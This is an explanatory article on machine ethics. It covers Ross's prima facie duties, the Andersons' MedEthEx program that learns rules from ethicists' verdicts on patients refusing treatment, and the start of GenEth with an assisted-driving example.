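# Learning which moral duty outweighs another from ethicists' judgments on cases: MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth

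## Prima facie duties and the missing rule for conflicts

MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth are computer systems that learn, or act on, rules for deciding which moral duty should prevail when duties conflict. The rules come from ethicists' verdicts on cases. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built the systems with collaborators between 2005 and 2019, first to advise health care workers and later for robots that look after elderly people. The work belongs to machine ethics, which tries to give machines an ethical standard to act on. It also took up an older problem in moral philosophy, that several respected theories list people's duties but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

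A medical case shows the difficulty. A patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses the drug because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. His doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. The duties to keep patients from harm and to do them good favour trying again, while the duty to respect their decisions favours accepting. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, hold that the doctor should accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. Many readers will agree, but the rule behind that verdict is harder to state, since it would also have to cover a patient who refuses the same drug out of fear or confusion.

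### Ross's duties and the four principles

The idea of a duty that can give way comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of his book *The Right and the Good* (1930), describes someone who could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose. Ross thought it plainly right to break the promise. The case counts against Kant's view that some duties, including promise-keeping, admit no exception in favour of relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall had held that there is only one duty, to produce the most good. Ross replied with a case in which keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce exactly equal amounts of good. If only the amount mattered, either choice would be equally right, yet he would not have hesitated to keep the promise. So a promise has some moral weight of its own, but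 other duties can outweigh it.

In Ross's sense, a prima facie duty is one that binds unless a stronger duty in the situation overrides it. Keeping a promise tends to make an act right, but whether the act is the person's actual duty depends on everything else that is morally significant about it. Ross apologised for the Latin, which suggests a first impression that may vanish on a closer look. He meant a duty whose claim persists even when it is overridden. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress still recognises the claim of the promise.

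Ross named seven such duties, each resting on a different kind of fact:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation;
- reparation: making good the wrongs one has done;
- gratitude: returning services that others have done one;
- justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people merit;
- beneficence: improving the condition of others;
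- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: not injuring others.

He offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". As 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) notes, he later reduced it to five duties by treating justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence.

Ross did rank some of these duties. He held that non-maleficence binds more strictly than beneficence, so in general one may not kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he also thought fidelity, reparation and gratitude generally weightier than the duty to promote the general good. These rankings hold only up to a point, because a great enough benefit can justify a harm or a broken promise, and Ross did not say how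 great it must be. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that he denied there was any algorithm for finding the most stringent duty.

His list also lacks a separate duty to respect what a patient decides. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress included one in their 1979 textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, whose framework of four principles became standard in medical ethics. Respect for autonomy requires health workers to leave people's choices free of controlling constraints and to give them the information they need to choose. Nonmaleficence forbids inflicting harm, beneficence requires preventing harm and promoting good, and justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. Anderson and colleagues connect the inclusion of autonomy with medicine's move away from paternalism. They call a patient's decision fully autonomous if the patient understands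 the situation well enough, no outside pressure or lack of money forces the choice, and no pain, medication or irrational fear distorts it.

Sources differ on whether preventing harm belongs to beneficence or nonmaleficence. The summary of the four principles in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* puts it under beneficence. Anderson and colleagues put it under nonmaleficence, so in their account a doctor who accepts the patient's refusal of the antibiotic breaches the duty not to harm, even though the infection causes the death.

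The four principles are not ranked either. Gillon (1994), in *Medical ethics*, an article recommending them to British doctors, concedes that they "do not provide ordered rules". Beauchamp and Childress instead describe a process they call balancing, which means reasoning about which norm should prevail in the case at hand. *Compassionate Principlism*, an article that proposes an alternative to their theory, reproduces their example. A physician has promised to take her son to the library when a patient turns out to need her. She asks herself how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take the emergency. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's life weighs more. The example shows what she should think about, but the case is easy. If the patient faced a painful night but no danger, answering the same questions would not settle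 which duty prevails. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that the difficulty arises because weighing the principles requires a view of which goods and evils matter, and the framework contains no theory of the good. Beauchamp and Childress are not troubled by this gap, because they think no general moral theory has ever produced a fully specified system of norms for health care.

### Four tests, and a program that failed one

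Anderson and colleagues were less relaxed about the missing rule, since a machine has to give an answer. They set four tests for any theory meant to guide action. It must be consistent, never making one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances. It must be complete, giving an answer for every dilemma a person might face. It must be practical, so that people can follow it. And it must agree with intuition, which is tested by comparing the actions it demands and forbids with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

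The first theory they programmed was hedonistic act utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham helped to create. It holds that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. They called the program JEREMY. For each person an action affected, the user rated the pleasure or displeasure from 2 (very pleasurable) to -2 (very displeasurable) and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total.

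The team considered the theory consistent and complete, and thought a program could make it practical. They thought a machine might even follow it better than people do, because a machine can do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every option. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) still held that the program had established that a machine can compute the right action according to a well-known theory.

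Utilitarianism can permit killing one unimportant person to save five, which most ethicists find intuitively wrong. On JEREMY's scale, five people who are very likely to benefit greatly add 8.0 to the total for the killing, and the victim subtracts 1.6. Better data would not fix this, because the fault lies in maximising a single quantity. The team kept JEREMY's practice of putting a number on what is at stake. In their later systems, a satisfaction or violation level, usually a whole number from -2 to +2, records how far an action fulfils or breaches one duty.

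They then applied the same four tests to Ross's theory and found that, without a procedure for conflicts, it can fail all of them. When duties conflict, one duty makes an action right while another makes it wrong, which they count as inconsistency. The theory then gives no single answer, so it is incomplete, and nobody can follow it. It also lets people rationalise whatever they want to do by calling the convenient duty the strongest, which may lead to acts that any ethicist would condemn.

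The charge of inconsistency is the weakest of these. By Ross's definition, each prima facie duty states only a tendency, and an act can tend to be right in one respect and wrong in another without contradiction. The complaints about completeness and practicality have more force, at least for anyone who expects a theory to deliver verdicts. Ross thought no principle could do this. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the best theory would keep several prima facie duties, as Ross's does, and add a decision procedure.

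### Rawls's procedure

They turned to John Rawls for a way to find such a procedure. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether a reasonable method exists for deciding between competing interests. He took inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions, as his model. Logicians can recover rules of evidence from the judgments of credibility that people already trust, and Rawls proposed to recover moral principles from trusted moral judgments in the same way.

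The first step in the procedure is to choose the judges. A competent judge has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind, tries to allow for personal bias and can imagine other people's interests as if they were his or her own. Rawls deliberately left the judge's moral principles out of this description. If judges had to accept certain principles to count as competent, their agreement with those principles would not be evidence for them.

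Rawls counted only some of these people's judgments, which he called considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. Other competent judges, at other times, must have decided similar cases the same way. The conflict must be real, not hypothetical, and preferably of an ordinary and not especially difficult kind. The judgment must not result from consciously applying an ethical principle, since using it to test that same principle would be circular.

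The next task is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdicts. A good fit with those verdicts is one reason to accept the principles. It also counts in their favour if competent judges come to accept them after open discussion, and if they settle disputed and new cases to the satisfaction of nearly all competent judges. The most demanding requirement is that people sometimes give up a judgment because it conflicts with a principle. Rawls's example is that people often blame someone for character traits that person would have had whatever they chose. When they consider the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, many accept the rule and withdraw the blame. Rawls did not expect quick or general success. He thought ethics would have to work "piece by piece", finding satisfactory principles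 for limited areas.

The method of Anderson and colleagues has the same outline. They find or create dilemmas in which duties conflict and ethicists agree on the answer, abstract a principle from those cases, test it on further cases and refine it to match what ethicists think about them. They accept created cases, whereas Rawls wanted only real conflicts. They also revise the principle to fit the ethicists' intuitions, but the procedure has no step at which an ethicist gives up a verdict because it conflicts with a good principle. It is also unclear how pre-theoretical the verdicts are. The team accept the refusal of the antibiotic on the ground that a health care worker must respect the fully autonomous decision of a competent adult, which is already a moral principle. If that principle produced the verdict, and did not merely summarize it afterwards, Rawls's condition against applying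 principles excludes the case.

The team call this approach "reflective equilibrium" and cite the 1951 article for it, as the Andersons do again in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now. The article is the right source for the procedure, but Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls’ Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, points out that it doesn't contain the term, which first appears in section 4 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He adds that the two accounts also differ in substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats the "wide" form as standard. In that form, a person adjusts principles and judgments to each other after considering rival principles and the arguments for them. The "narrow" form fits principles to a person's initial judgments and allows only minor corrections to those judgments. The Andersons' approach is much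 closer to the narrow form.

### Learning a rule from examples

Anderson and colleagues used a mechanical method to discover principles, although Rawls remarked that "there are no mechanical methods of discovery" for the principles he sought. Their method, inductive logic programming (ILP), is a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples and background facts.

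A family tree is enough to show how it works. Suppose a program has four facts: Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben is a parent of Cara, Dev is a parent of Eli, and Eli is a parent of Faye. It has to learn when one person is a grandparent of another. The positive examples are Ann with Cara and Dev with Faye, and the negative example is Ann with Ben. Here are three candidate rules:

- "X is a grandparent of Y if X has a child" covers both positive examples, but it covers Ann and Ben as well. It is complete and inconsistent.
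- "X is a grandparent of Y if X is Ann and Y is Cara" excludes the negative example and misses Dev and Faye. It is consistent and incomplete.
- "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y" covers every positive example and no negative one, so it is complete and consistent.

When no single condition will do, the program can learn several alternatives, called clauses, and the rule holds if any one of them holds.

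Completeness and consistency in this technical sense concern only the examples supplied, so they are much weaker than the tests of the same names that the team applied to moral theories. The rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X has a child and Y has none" is also complete and consistent on these three examples, but it makes Ann the grandmother of Faye, who is not related to her. It would take a fourth example to expose the mistake, because the three supplied fit this rule as well as the correct one.

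Anderson and colleagues preferred rules of this kind to a fixed numerical weight for each duty. They did not know whether duties form an order at all, or whether "outweighs" is transitive, so that if one duty outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, the first must outweigh the third. They thought simple weights could not express relationships without these properties. Explicit rules also let them check automatically that a learned principle did not contradict itself from case to case, and made it easier to add background knowledge about duties.

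The relation to learn with ILP is "supersedes", which holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. An expert describes the two actions by their levels on each duty and names the right one, so the method can learn only where ethicists agree. The refusal of the antibiotic becomes a positive example, in which accepting the patient's decision supersedes trying again to change the patient's mind. Swapping the two actions gives a negative example, which the ethicist does not have to judge separately.

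## MedEthEx: a rule for patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx deals with only one dilemma, and the refused antibiotic is a case of it. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and her patient, a competent adult, has refused it. She can accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) present the program as an adviser to health workers in this position. They hoped it would be a step towards machines that treat people in need of care with some moral sensitivity.

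Anderson and colleagues started with an adviser, and with medicine, for practical reasons. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a small number of situations. Its users supply the facts of the case, which a machine would struggle to collect, and they can ignore the advice. The team also thought that biomedical ethicists agree more often than ethicists in other fields, which matters because the method learns only from verdicts that ethicists agree on.

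The dilemma involves three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. It does not involve the fourth, justice, which the team left for later because they were unsure how far bioethicists agree about it. Neither option lets the doctor force treatment on the patient, and the most the doctor can do against the patient's wishes is keep arguing for it.

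### Turning a refusal into numbers

In this dilemma every level on every duty has a fixed meaning.

| Level | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker complies and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The worker complies but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
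| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| -1 | This action will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The worker does not give way at once but tries again |
| -2 | This action will probably cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | Not used |

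Autonomy has no 0 because every refusal involves it, and no -2 because nobody imposes the treatment.

The two actions have opposite values for harm and benefit. If trying again would probably prevent severe harm (+2), then accepting the refusal would probably lead to it (-2). Cases therefore vary in how much harm the treatment could prevent and how much benefit it could offer (none, some or a great deal of each), and in whether the refusal is fully autonomous. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

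The coding builds in some assumptions. Trying again gets full credit for preventing the harm, although the patient may well refuse a second time. It also loses one point for autonomy, whatever the patient's state of mind. Only the autonomy score for accepting the refusal changes, from +1 if the refusal is doubtful to +2 if it is fully autonomous. That one-point difference is the program's only information about how well the patient understands the situation or how freely he is choosing.

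The program works with duty differentials, meaning one action's level on a duty minus the other action's level. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal has the levels -2, -2 and +2 for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and trying again has +2, +2 and -1. Accepting therefore has the differentials -4, -4 and +3. The verdict is that accepting is right, so the +3 for autonomy outweighs the two -4s.

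### Four cases to learn from

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases, including the antibiotic refusal. In another, a patient has a virus that must run its course. A medicine could relieve some of the symptoms, but he won't take it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision rests on misinformation, so it is not fully autonomous. The doctor should still accept it because little good is at stake. The differentials for accepting are 0, -2 and +2.

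A third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more fairly pain-free months. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again to change his mind, and the differentials for trying again are +2, +2 and -2. The coding counts the lost months twice, as harm because he dies sooner and as lost benefit because he misses a somewhat longer life.

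The remaining patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him for it, and his career and social life have suffered. Simple, safe surgery would remove it, but he has resigned himself to being an outcast and refuses. His doctor is convinced that he is refusing because the growth has made him depressed, and that surgery could transform his life. The differentials are 0, +4 and -2, and the doctor should try again.

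Swapping the two actions produces a negative case with every sign reversed, so the antibiotic case becomes +4, +4, -3. The learned principle must cover the four original combinations and exclude the four reversed ones.

### From cases to clauses

The program begins with the most general hypothesis, that every action supersedes every other, which covers all the positive and negative cases. When the hypothesis covers a negative case, the program makes it more specific by raising the minimum differential required on some duty or by adding another clause. Differentials run from -4 to +4, so a minimum of -4 rules nothing out.

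The published clauses follow from the four cases if each minimum rises only as far as necessary, and the derivation is short enough to do by hand.

In the antibiotic case, the rule has to admit -4 for nonmaleficence, -4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy, and exclude +4, +4 and -3. Raising the minimum for nonmaleficence or beneficence would exclude the positive case, which already has the lowest possible value on both. The minimum for autonomy therefore has to rise, and -2 is just high enough to exclude the negative case. One action now supersedes another unless it is worse on autonomy by three points or more.

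The rumour case already satisfies this rule, but its reversal, 0, +2, -2, does too, so the minimum for autonomy rises to -1. The program has now learned to accept every refusal, whatever the consequences.

The chemotherapy case shows that this goes too far. Its reversal, -2, -2, +2, describes accepting the deluded patient's decision, and the rule admits it. No single clause can put this right, because any set of minimums loose enough for both the antibiotic case and the rumour case also lets the bad combination in. So the clause has to split:

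- For the antibiotic case, the minimum for autonomy rises to 3, a level that only a fully autonomous refusal can reach.
- For the rumour case, the minimum for nonmaleficence rises to -1. Accepting a doubtful refusal is then right only if no preventable harm follows.
- The chemotherapy verdict needs a clause of its own. The reversed rumour case matches it on beneficence and autonomy, so only nonmaleficence can tell the two apart, and there the minimum becomes 1. To exclude the reversed antibiotic case, the minimum for autonomy becomes -2.

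The facial growth case requires two last changes to the rule. Its reversal (0, -4, +2) satisfies the rumour clause, and raising that clause's minimum for beneficence to -3 excludes it. The case itself satisfies none of the three clauses, because the growth is coded as doing no harm and the refusal is not fully autonomous. A fourth clause covers it, with a minimum of 3 for beneficence and -2 for autonomy.

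These are the clauses that Anderson and colleagues published. One action supersedes another if it meets all three minimums in any row.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Case that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 | Antibiotic |
| 2 | -1 | -3 | -1 | Rumour |
| 3 | 1 | any | -2 | Chemotherapy |
| 4 | any | 3 | -2 | Facial growth |

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, uses this form to define a principle. It is a set of clauses, each listing the lowest acceptable differential for every duty.

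Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise she should accept it. The doctor therefore accepts the religious patient's refusal under clause 1, but tries again under clause 3 with a patient who refuses the same antibiotic out of confusion or an irrational fear, even though both patients face death without it.

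The clauses also apply to cases that the program was not trained on. Suppose the untreated infection would cause complications, but no severe ones, and the religious patient still refuses the drug. Clause 1 again favours accepting the refusal. This inference is hard to fault, because if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal when it means death, she should also accept it when less is at stake. This kind of inference is called dominance, which means that a verdict still holds when every duty differential favours the chosen action at least as much as before.

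Clause 1 relies only on dominance. The other three go further because the program extends a clause to any space around a training case that contains no known negative case. The team called the space that clause 2 covers "somewhat speculative" but defended the practice by arguing that the program can narrow a clause when a counterexample turns up. Clause 3, for example, leaves beneficence open. The chemotherapy patient stood to lose both health and benefit, but under this clause a doctor should also try again when there is some harm to prevent and no benefit to gain. The program had been given no verdict on that combination, and it is unclear how far four cases can justify the advice.

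### All 18 cases

The table shows how the four clauses apply to each case. It lists the preferred action's differentials in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, and its last column gives the lowest-numbered clause that covers the case.

| Refusal fully autonomous? | Harm to prevent | Benefit to gain | Verdict | Differentials | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | None | Accept | 0, 0, +3 | 1 |
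| Yes | None | Some | Accept | 0, -2, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | None | Great | Accept | 0, -4, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | Some | None | Accept | -2, 0, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | Some | Some | Accept | -2, -2, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | Some | Great | Accept | -2, -4, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | Severe | None | Accept | -4, 0, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | Severe | Some | Accept | -4, -2, +3 | 1 |
| Yes | Severe | Great | Accept (antibiotic) | -4, -4, +3 | 1 |
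| No | None | None | Accept | 0, 0, +2 | 2 |
| No | None | Some | Accept (rumour) | 0, -2, +2 | 2 |
| No | None | Great | Try again (facial growth) | 0, +4, -2 | 4 |
| No | Some | None | Try again | +2, 0, -2 | 3 |
| No | Some | Some | Try again (chemotherapy) | +2, +2, -2 | 3 |
| No | Some | Great | Try again | +2, +4, -2 | 3 |
| No | Severe | None | Try again | +4, 0, -2 | 3 |
| No | Severe | Some | Try again | +4, +2, -2 | 3 |
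| No | Severe | Great | Try again | +4, +4, -2 | 3 |

Clause 1 covers nine cases. Clause 2 adds two, clause 3 adds six and clause 4 adds one. Clause 4 also covers two of clause 3's cases, those with great benefit and some or severe harm. Anderson and colleagues note that other sets of clauses could cover the same 18 cases, and that their program gives priority to clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. None of the 18 reversed cases satisfies any clause, so within this dilemma the principle never recommends both actions for the same case.

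The cases in two rows are hardly dilemmas. The treatment would neither prevent harm nor do any good, so nothing counts against accepting the refusal, and it is hard to see why the health worker recommended the treatment.

### Could weights have done the same job?

Anderson and colleagues rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight because they thought it could not capture how duties relate. There are only 18 cases, so this claim can be checked.

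Let N, B and A be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. An action's total is the sum of its differentials, each multiplied by its weight, and the action with a positive total is the right one. The antibiotic verdict then requires 3A > 4N + 4B. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2N + 2B > 2A, and therefore 4N + 4B > 4A. Together they require 3A > 4A, which is possible only if A is negative, which would mean that respecting a patient's wishes counts against an action.

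The other two training cases rule out a negative A. The rumour case requires A to be greater than B, and the facial growth case requires 2B to be greater than A, so A and B must both be positive. The row with some harm and no benefit leads to the same contradiction more directly. It requires N to be greater than A, and since A and B are positive, 4N + 4B cannot then be less than 3A. On these numbers, the team was right that no set of weights reproduces the verdicts.

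The problem is the team's scale, on which accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point higher than accepting a doubtful one. The difference is much larger in the verdicts, where a fully autonomous refusal outweighs any amount of harm and a doubtful one is outweighed by any harm at all. Weights multiply the differences on the scale, and this scale makes the most important difference small.

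If the team had coded accepting a fully autonomous refusal as +8 and left every other level unchanged, weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 3 for autonomy and 2 for beneficence would have reproduced all 18 verdicts. For a doubtful refusal, autonomy contributes 6 points in favour of accepting (a differential of 2 times a weight of 3). Some benefit contributes only 4 points to trying again, but either some harm or great benefit contributes 8, which is enough to outweigh autonomy. For a fully autonomous refusal, autonomy contributes 27 points, and harm and benefit together contribute at most 24. The smallest whole-number level that works is +6, with slightly different weights.

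The argument against weights therefore depends on the choice of an evenly spaced scale. The principles of Beauchamp and Childress do not specify how far apart the three autonomy levels should be, so a developer could have chosen the spacing to fit the verdicts and kept a weighted sum.

The clauses have an advantage when nobody knows how far apart the levels should be, because they depend much less on those distances than a weighted sum does. If +8 replaces +2, the four published clauses still give the same 18 verdicts with their minimums unchanged. A weighted sum would need someone to find good distances as well as good weights.

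Some descriptions of MedEthEx get this wrong. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi correctly write that the program learns the relation "supersedes" by ILP, but they also write that it gives each duty a weight and chooses the action with the greatest weighted sum. The calculation above rules out the weighted sum, at least with positive weights and the published levels. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* states that duties need not carry equal weight or form a weighted hierarchy. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) itself uses weights to settle conflicts between principles, but it accurately describes the Andersons' programs as deriving decision rules from ethicists' intuitions about training cases.

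In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) raise an objection that also relies on treating the levels as numbers to add up. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for fraud, because the conviction will please the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 people benefit by one point each, they argue, the Andersons' approach must set the violation of her autonomy at -10,001 to condemn the act, but only at -2 if a single shareholder benefits. They see no reason why the value of one person's autonomy should depend on how many others benefit.

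A learned principle does not have to add anything up. Clause 1 sets a minimum for autonomy and none for the other duties, so autonomy can prevail against any amount of benefit. But their example does expose a weakness in the levels. Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of a benefit, its duration and the number of people affected into one number, and a scale that stops at +2 cannot record the difference between 3 beneficiaries and 10,000. The problem does not show up in MedEthEx because it counts harm and benefit only to the patient who refuses.

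### From a doctor's answers to a verdict

The team put a question-based interface between the user and the learned principle because doctors do not think about patients in levels from -2 to +2. For each duty, the interface contains a finite-state automaton, a network of states in which each possible answer leads to another state. The starting and intermediate states are questions about the case, and the final states are either levels for that duty or requests for more information. The team based the questions on what ethicists know about this type of dilemma.

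For the man with the virus, the interface might first ask his doctor whether he understands his condition and what will probably happen without the medicine. She answers no, because he believes a rumour about the medicine's safety. His refusal is therefore less than fully autonomous, so accepting it gets +1 for autonomy and trying again gets -1. If she had answered yes, the interface would have asked about the other conditions of full autonomy, including whether the refusal rests on irrational fears or on values that are likely to change. Her answers to questions about harm and benefit then determine the remaining levels.

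Once the levels are set, a decision procedure subtracts one action's levels from the other's and checks whether the differences satisfy any clause of the rule. It then repeats the check with the actions reversed. If one action supersedes the other, the program recommends it. For the man with the virus, accepting his refusal satisfies clause 2 and trying again to change his mind satisfies no clause, so the program recommends accepting it.

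The interface does the arithmetic, but the doctor still has to make the harder judgments, such as whether a fear is irrational or whether a long-held value is likely to change. Two good doctors can disagree about these. In seven of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, the verdict depends entirely on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. A doctor who thought that the man with the facial growth was calmly resigned rather than depressed would get the opposite advice.

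### Whose verdicts the program learned

The training verdicts came from *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock about deciding for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and from the project ethicist, Susan Leigh Anderson. According to the team, her views reflect a general consensus. Hooker and Kim say more bluntly that the Andersons assume the answers are correct, based on Buchanan and Brock.

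Buchanan and Brock write about competence, which differs from the full autonomy that MedEthEx asks about. *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of Stanford course notes, summarises their position. A patient is either competent to decide or needs someone else to decide, but the threshold for competence depends on the decision. The greater and likelier the harm from refusing a treatment, the more understanding and reasoning the patient must show before others accept the refusal without question. Buchanan and Brock defend this sliding standard as a way to balance a patient's well-being against self-determination.

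MedEthEx assumes that the patient is competent and treats harm and autonomy as separate inputs. Its definitions of the autonomy levels leave open whether a refusal should have to meet a higher standard to count as fully autonomous when the harm is greater. If the user follows Buchanan and Brock, she demands more of the man who will die without his antibiotic than of the man with the virus, and the severity of the harm then affects the result twice, once through the autonomy level and once directly. If she holds both men to the same standard, she departs from their book, which supplied many of the verdicts.

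### Does the rule support Ross on harm and benefit?

Anderson and colleagues claimed that the learned principle supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The table does contain such an asymmetry. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, the prospect of some harm is enough to make trying again right, but the prospect of losing some benefit is not.

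That is thin support for Ross, partly because the training cases don't establish the asymmetry. The rumour case shows that some benefit is not enough, but no training case shows that some harm is enough without any benefit, because both were at stake for the chemotherapy patient. The program filled in that row by leaving beneficence open in clause 3. A narrower clause that also required some benefit would have fitted the four cases equally well. The team held that the principle gives the right answer in the untrained cases too. If so, the support for Ross comes from the ethicists' verdict on this row, and the program contributed a guess that agreed with them.

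MedEthEx also counts more as harm than Ross does. Ross's duty of nonmaleficence is a duty not to injure others, but in MedEthEx a doctor breaches nonmaleficence by accepting a refusal, even though the disease causes the injury. Anyone who classes preventing harm as beneficence would say that the table compares two kinds of beneficence, preventing harm and adding benefit. Preventing harm may well be more urgent than adding benefit, but Ross's claim was about causing harm.

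The most serious difficulty is that harm and benefit never conflict in this dilemma. Both always favour trying again, and autonomy always favours accepting, so the 18 verdicts don't show which of the two should prevail. The clauses don't settle it either. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments and the patient has no preference. One treatment would prevent some harm, and the other would improve the patient's life significantly. The first has differentials of +2 for preventing harm, -4 for benefit and 0 for autonomy, so it supersedes the second by clause 3. The second has differentials of -2, +4 and 0, so it supersedes the first by clause 4. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, which breaks the team's own requirement of consistency, although this never happens within the dilemma that produced it. When the Andersons later reused the rule to decide when a machine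 should remind a patient to take medication, they chose another dilemma in which harm and benefit favour the same action.

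## GenEth: finding the relevant duties through dialogue with an ethicist

MedEthEx could learn from four cases because Anderson and colleagues had already chosen the three duties and defined what each level meant. Anyone who wants a principle for a different dilemma has to repeat this work. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that makes it part of the learning process. GenEth begins with no duties or scales. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions and then adds cases one at a time, and the program adds duties or extends their ranges when a case requires it.

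MedEthEx advised health workers, whereas the Andersons wanted GenEth to produce principles for machines that act by themselves. They expected this to be easier in one respect, because they thought ethicists were more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. They also held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They used GenEth on four dilemmas: reminding a patient to take medication, the refused treatment case from MedEthEx, search and rescue, and assisted driving. A small panel of ethicists mostly agreed with the answers.

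### The parts of a principle

The 2014 paper defines five terms, each of which builds on the ones before it.

- A feature is something about an action that matters ethically, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. A whole number gives the degree to which the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. If the duty is to maximise the feature, an action's level on the duty is the same number as its degree of the feature. If the duty is to minimise it, the sign flips, so an action with a harm of 2 has a level of -2 on the duty to minimise harm.
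- An action is a list of its levels on all the duties.
- A case is the list of duty differentials between two actions, with the right action first.
- A principle is a set of clauses of the kind that MedEthEx learned.

In symbols, with n duties and m clauses, action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δdᵢ is the differential on duty i, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the minimum that clause j sets for it.

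The definition of an action is the most demanding of the five, because it makes two actions with the same levels morally identical for GenEth, even if they differ in other ways. The definition of a case removes anything the two actions have in common. The Andersons considered adding time and probability, but they regard these as "meta-features", which affect an action's levels without being ethical features. The program that uses the principle would have to account for them when it works out the levels.

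### Six cases for a car that can take over

The worked example is about whether a car's automatic control should take over when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The paper uses five features, and the duty is to maximise each one. The lists in the table follow this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing harm to people.

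| Case | Situation | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Right action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | 1, -1, -1, 0, 0 | 1, -1, 1, 0, 0 | Leave | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | 1, 1, -1, 0, 0 | 1, -1, 1, 0, 0 | Take control | 0, 2, -2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | 0, 0, -1, 1, -1 | 0, 0, 1, -1, 1 | Leave | 0, 0, 2, -2, 2 |
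| 4 | A hay bale is ahead, a vehicle is close behind, and the driver starts to brake | -1, 0, -1, 0, 2 | -2, 0, 1, 0, -2 | Take control | 1, 0, -2, 0, 4 |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | 0, 0, -1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, -2, 0 | Take control | 0, 0, -2, 4, 0 |
| 6 | A person is ahead, and the driver has not begun to brake | 0, 0, -1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, -1 | Take control | 0, 0, -2, 0, 2 |

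In case 1, both actions avoid the object and leave the lane, so these levels cancel in the differentials. The program learns only that the driver should stay in control when nothing else is at stake.

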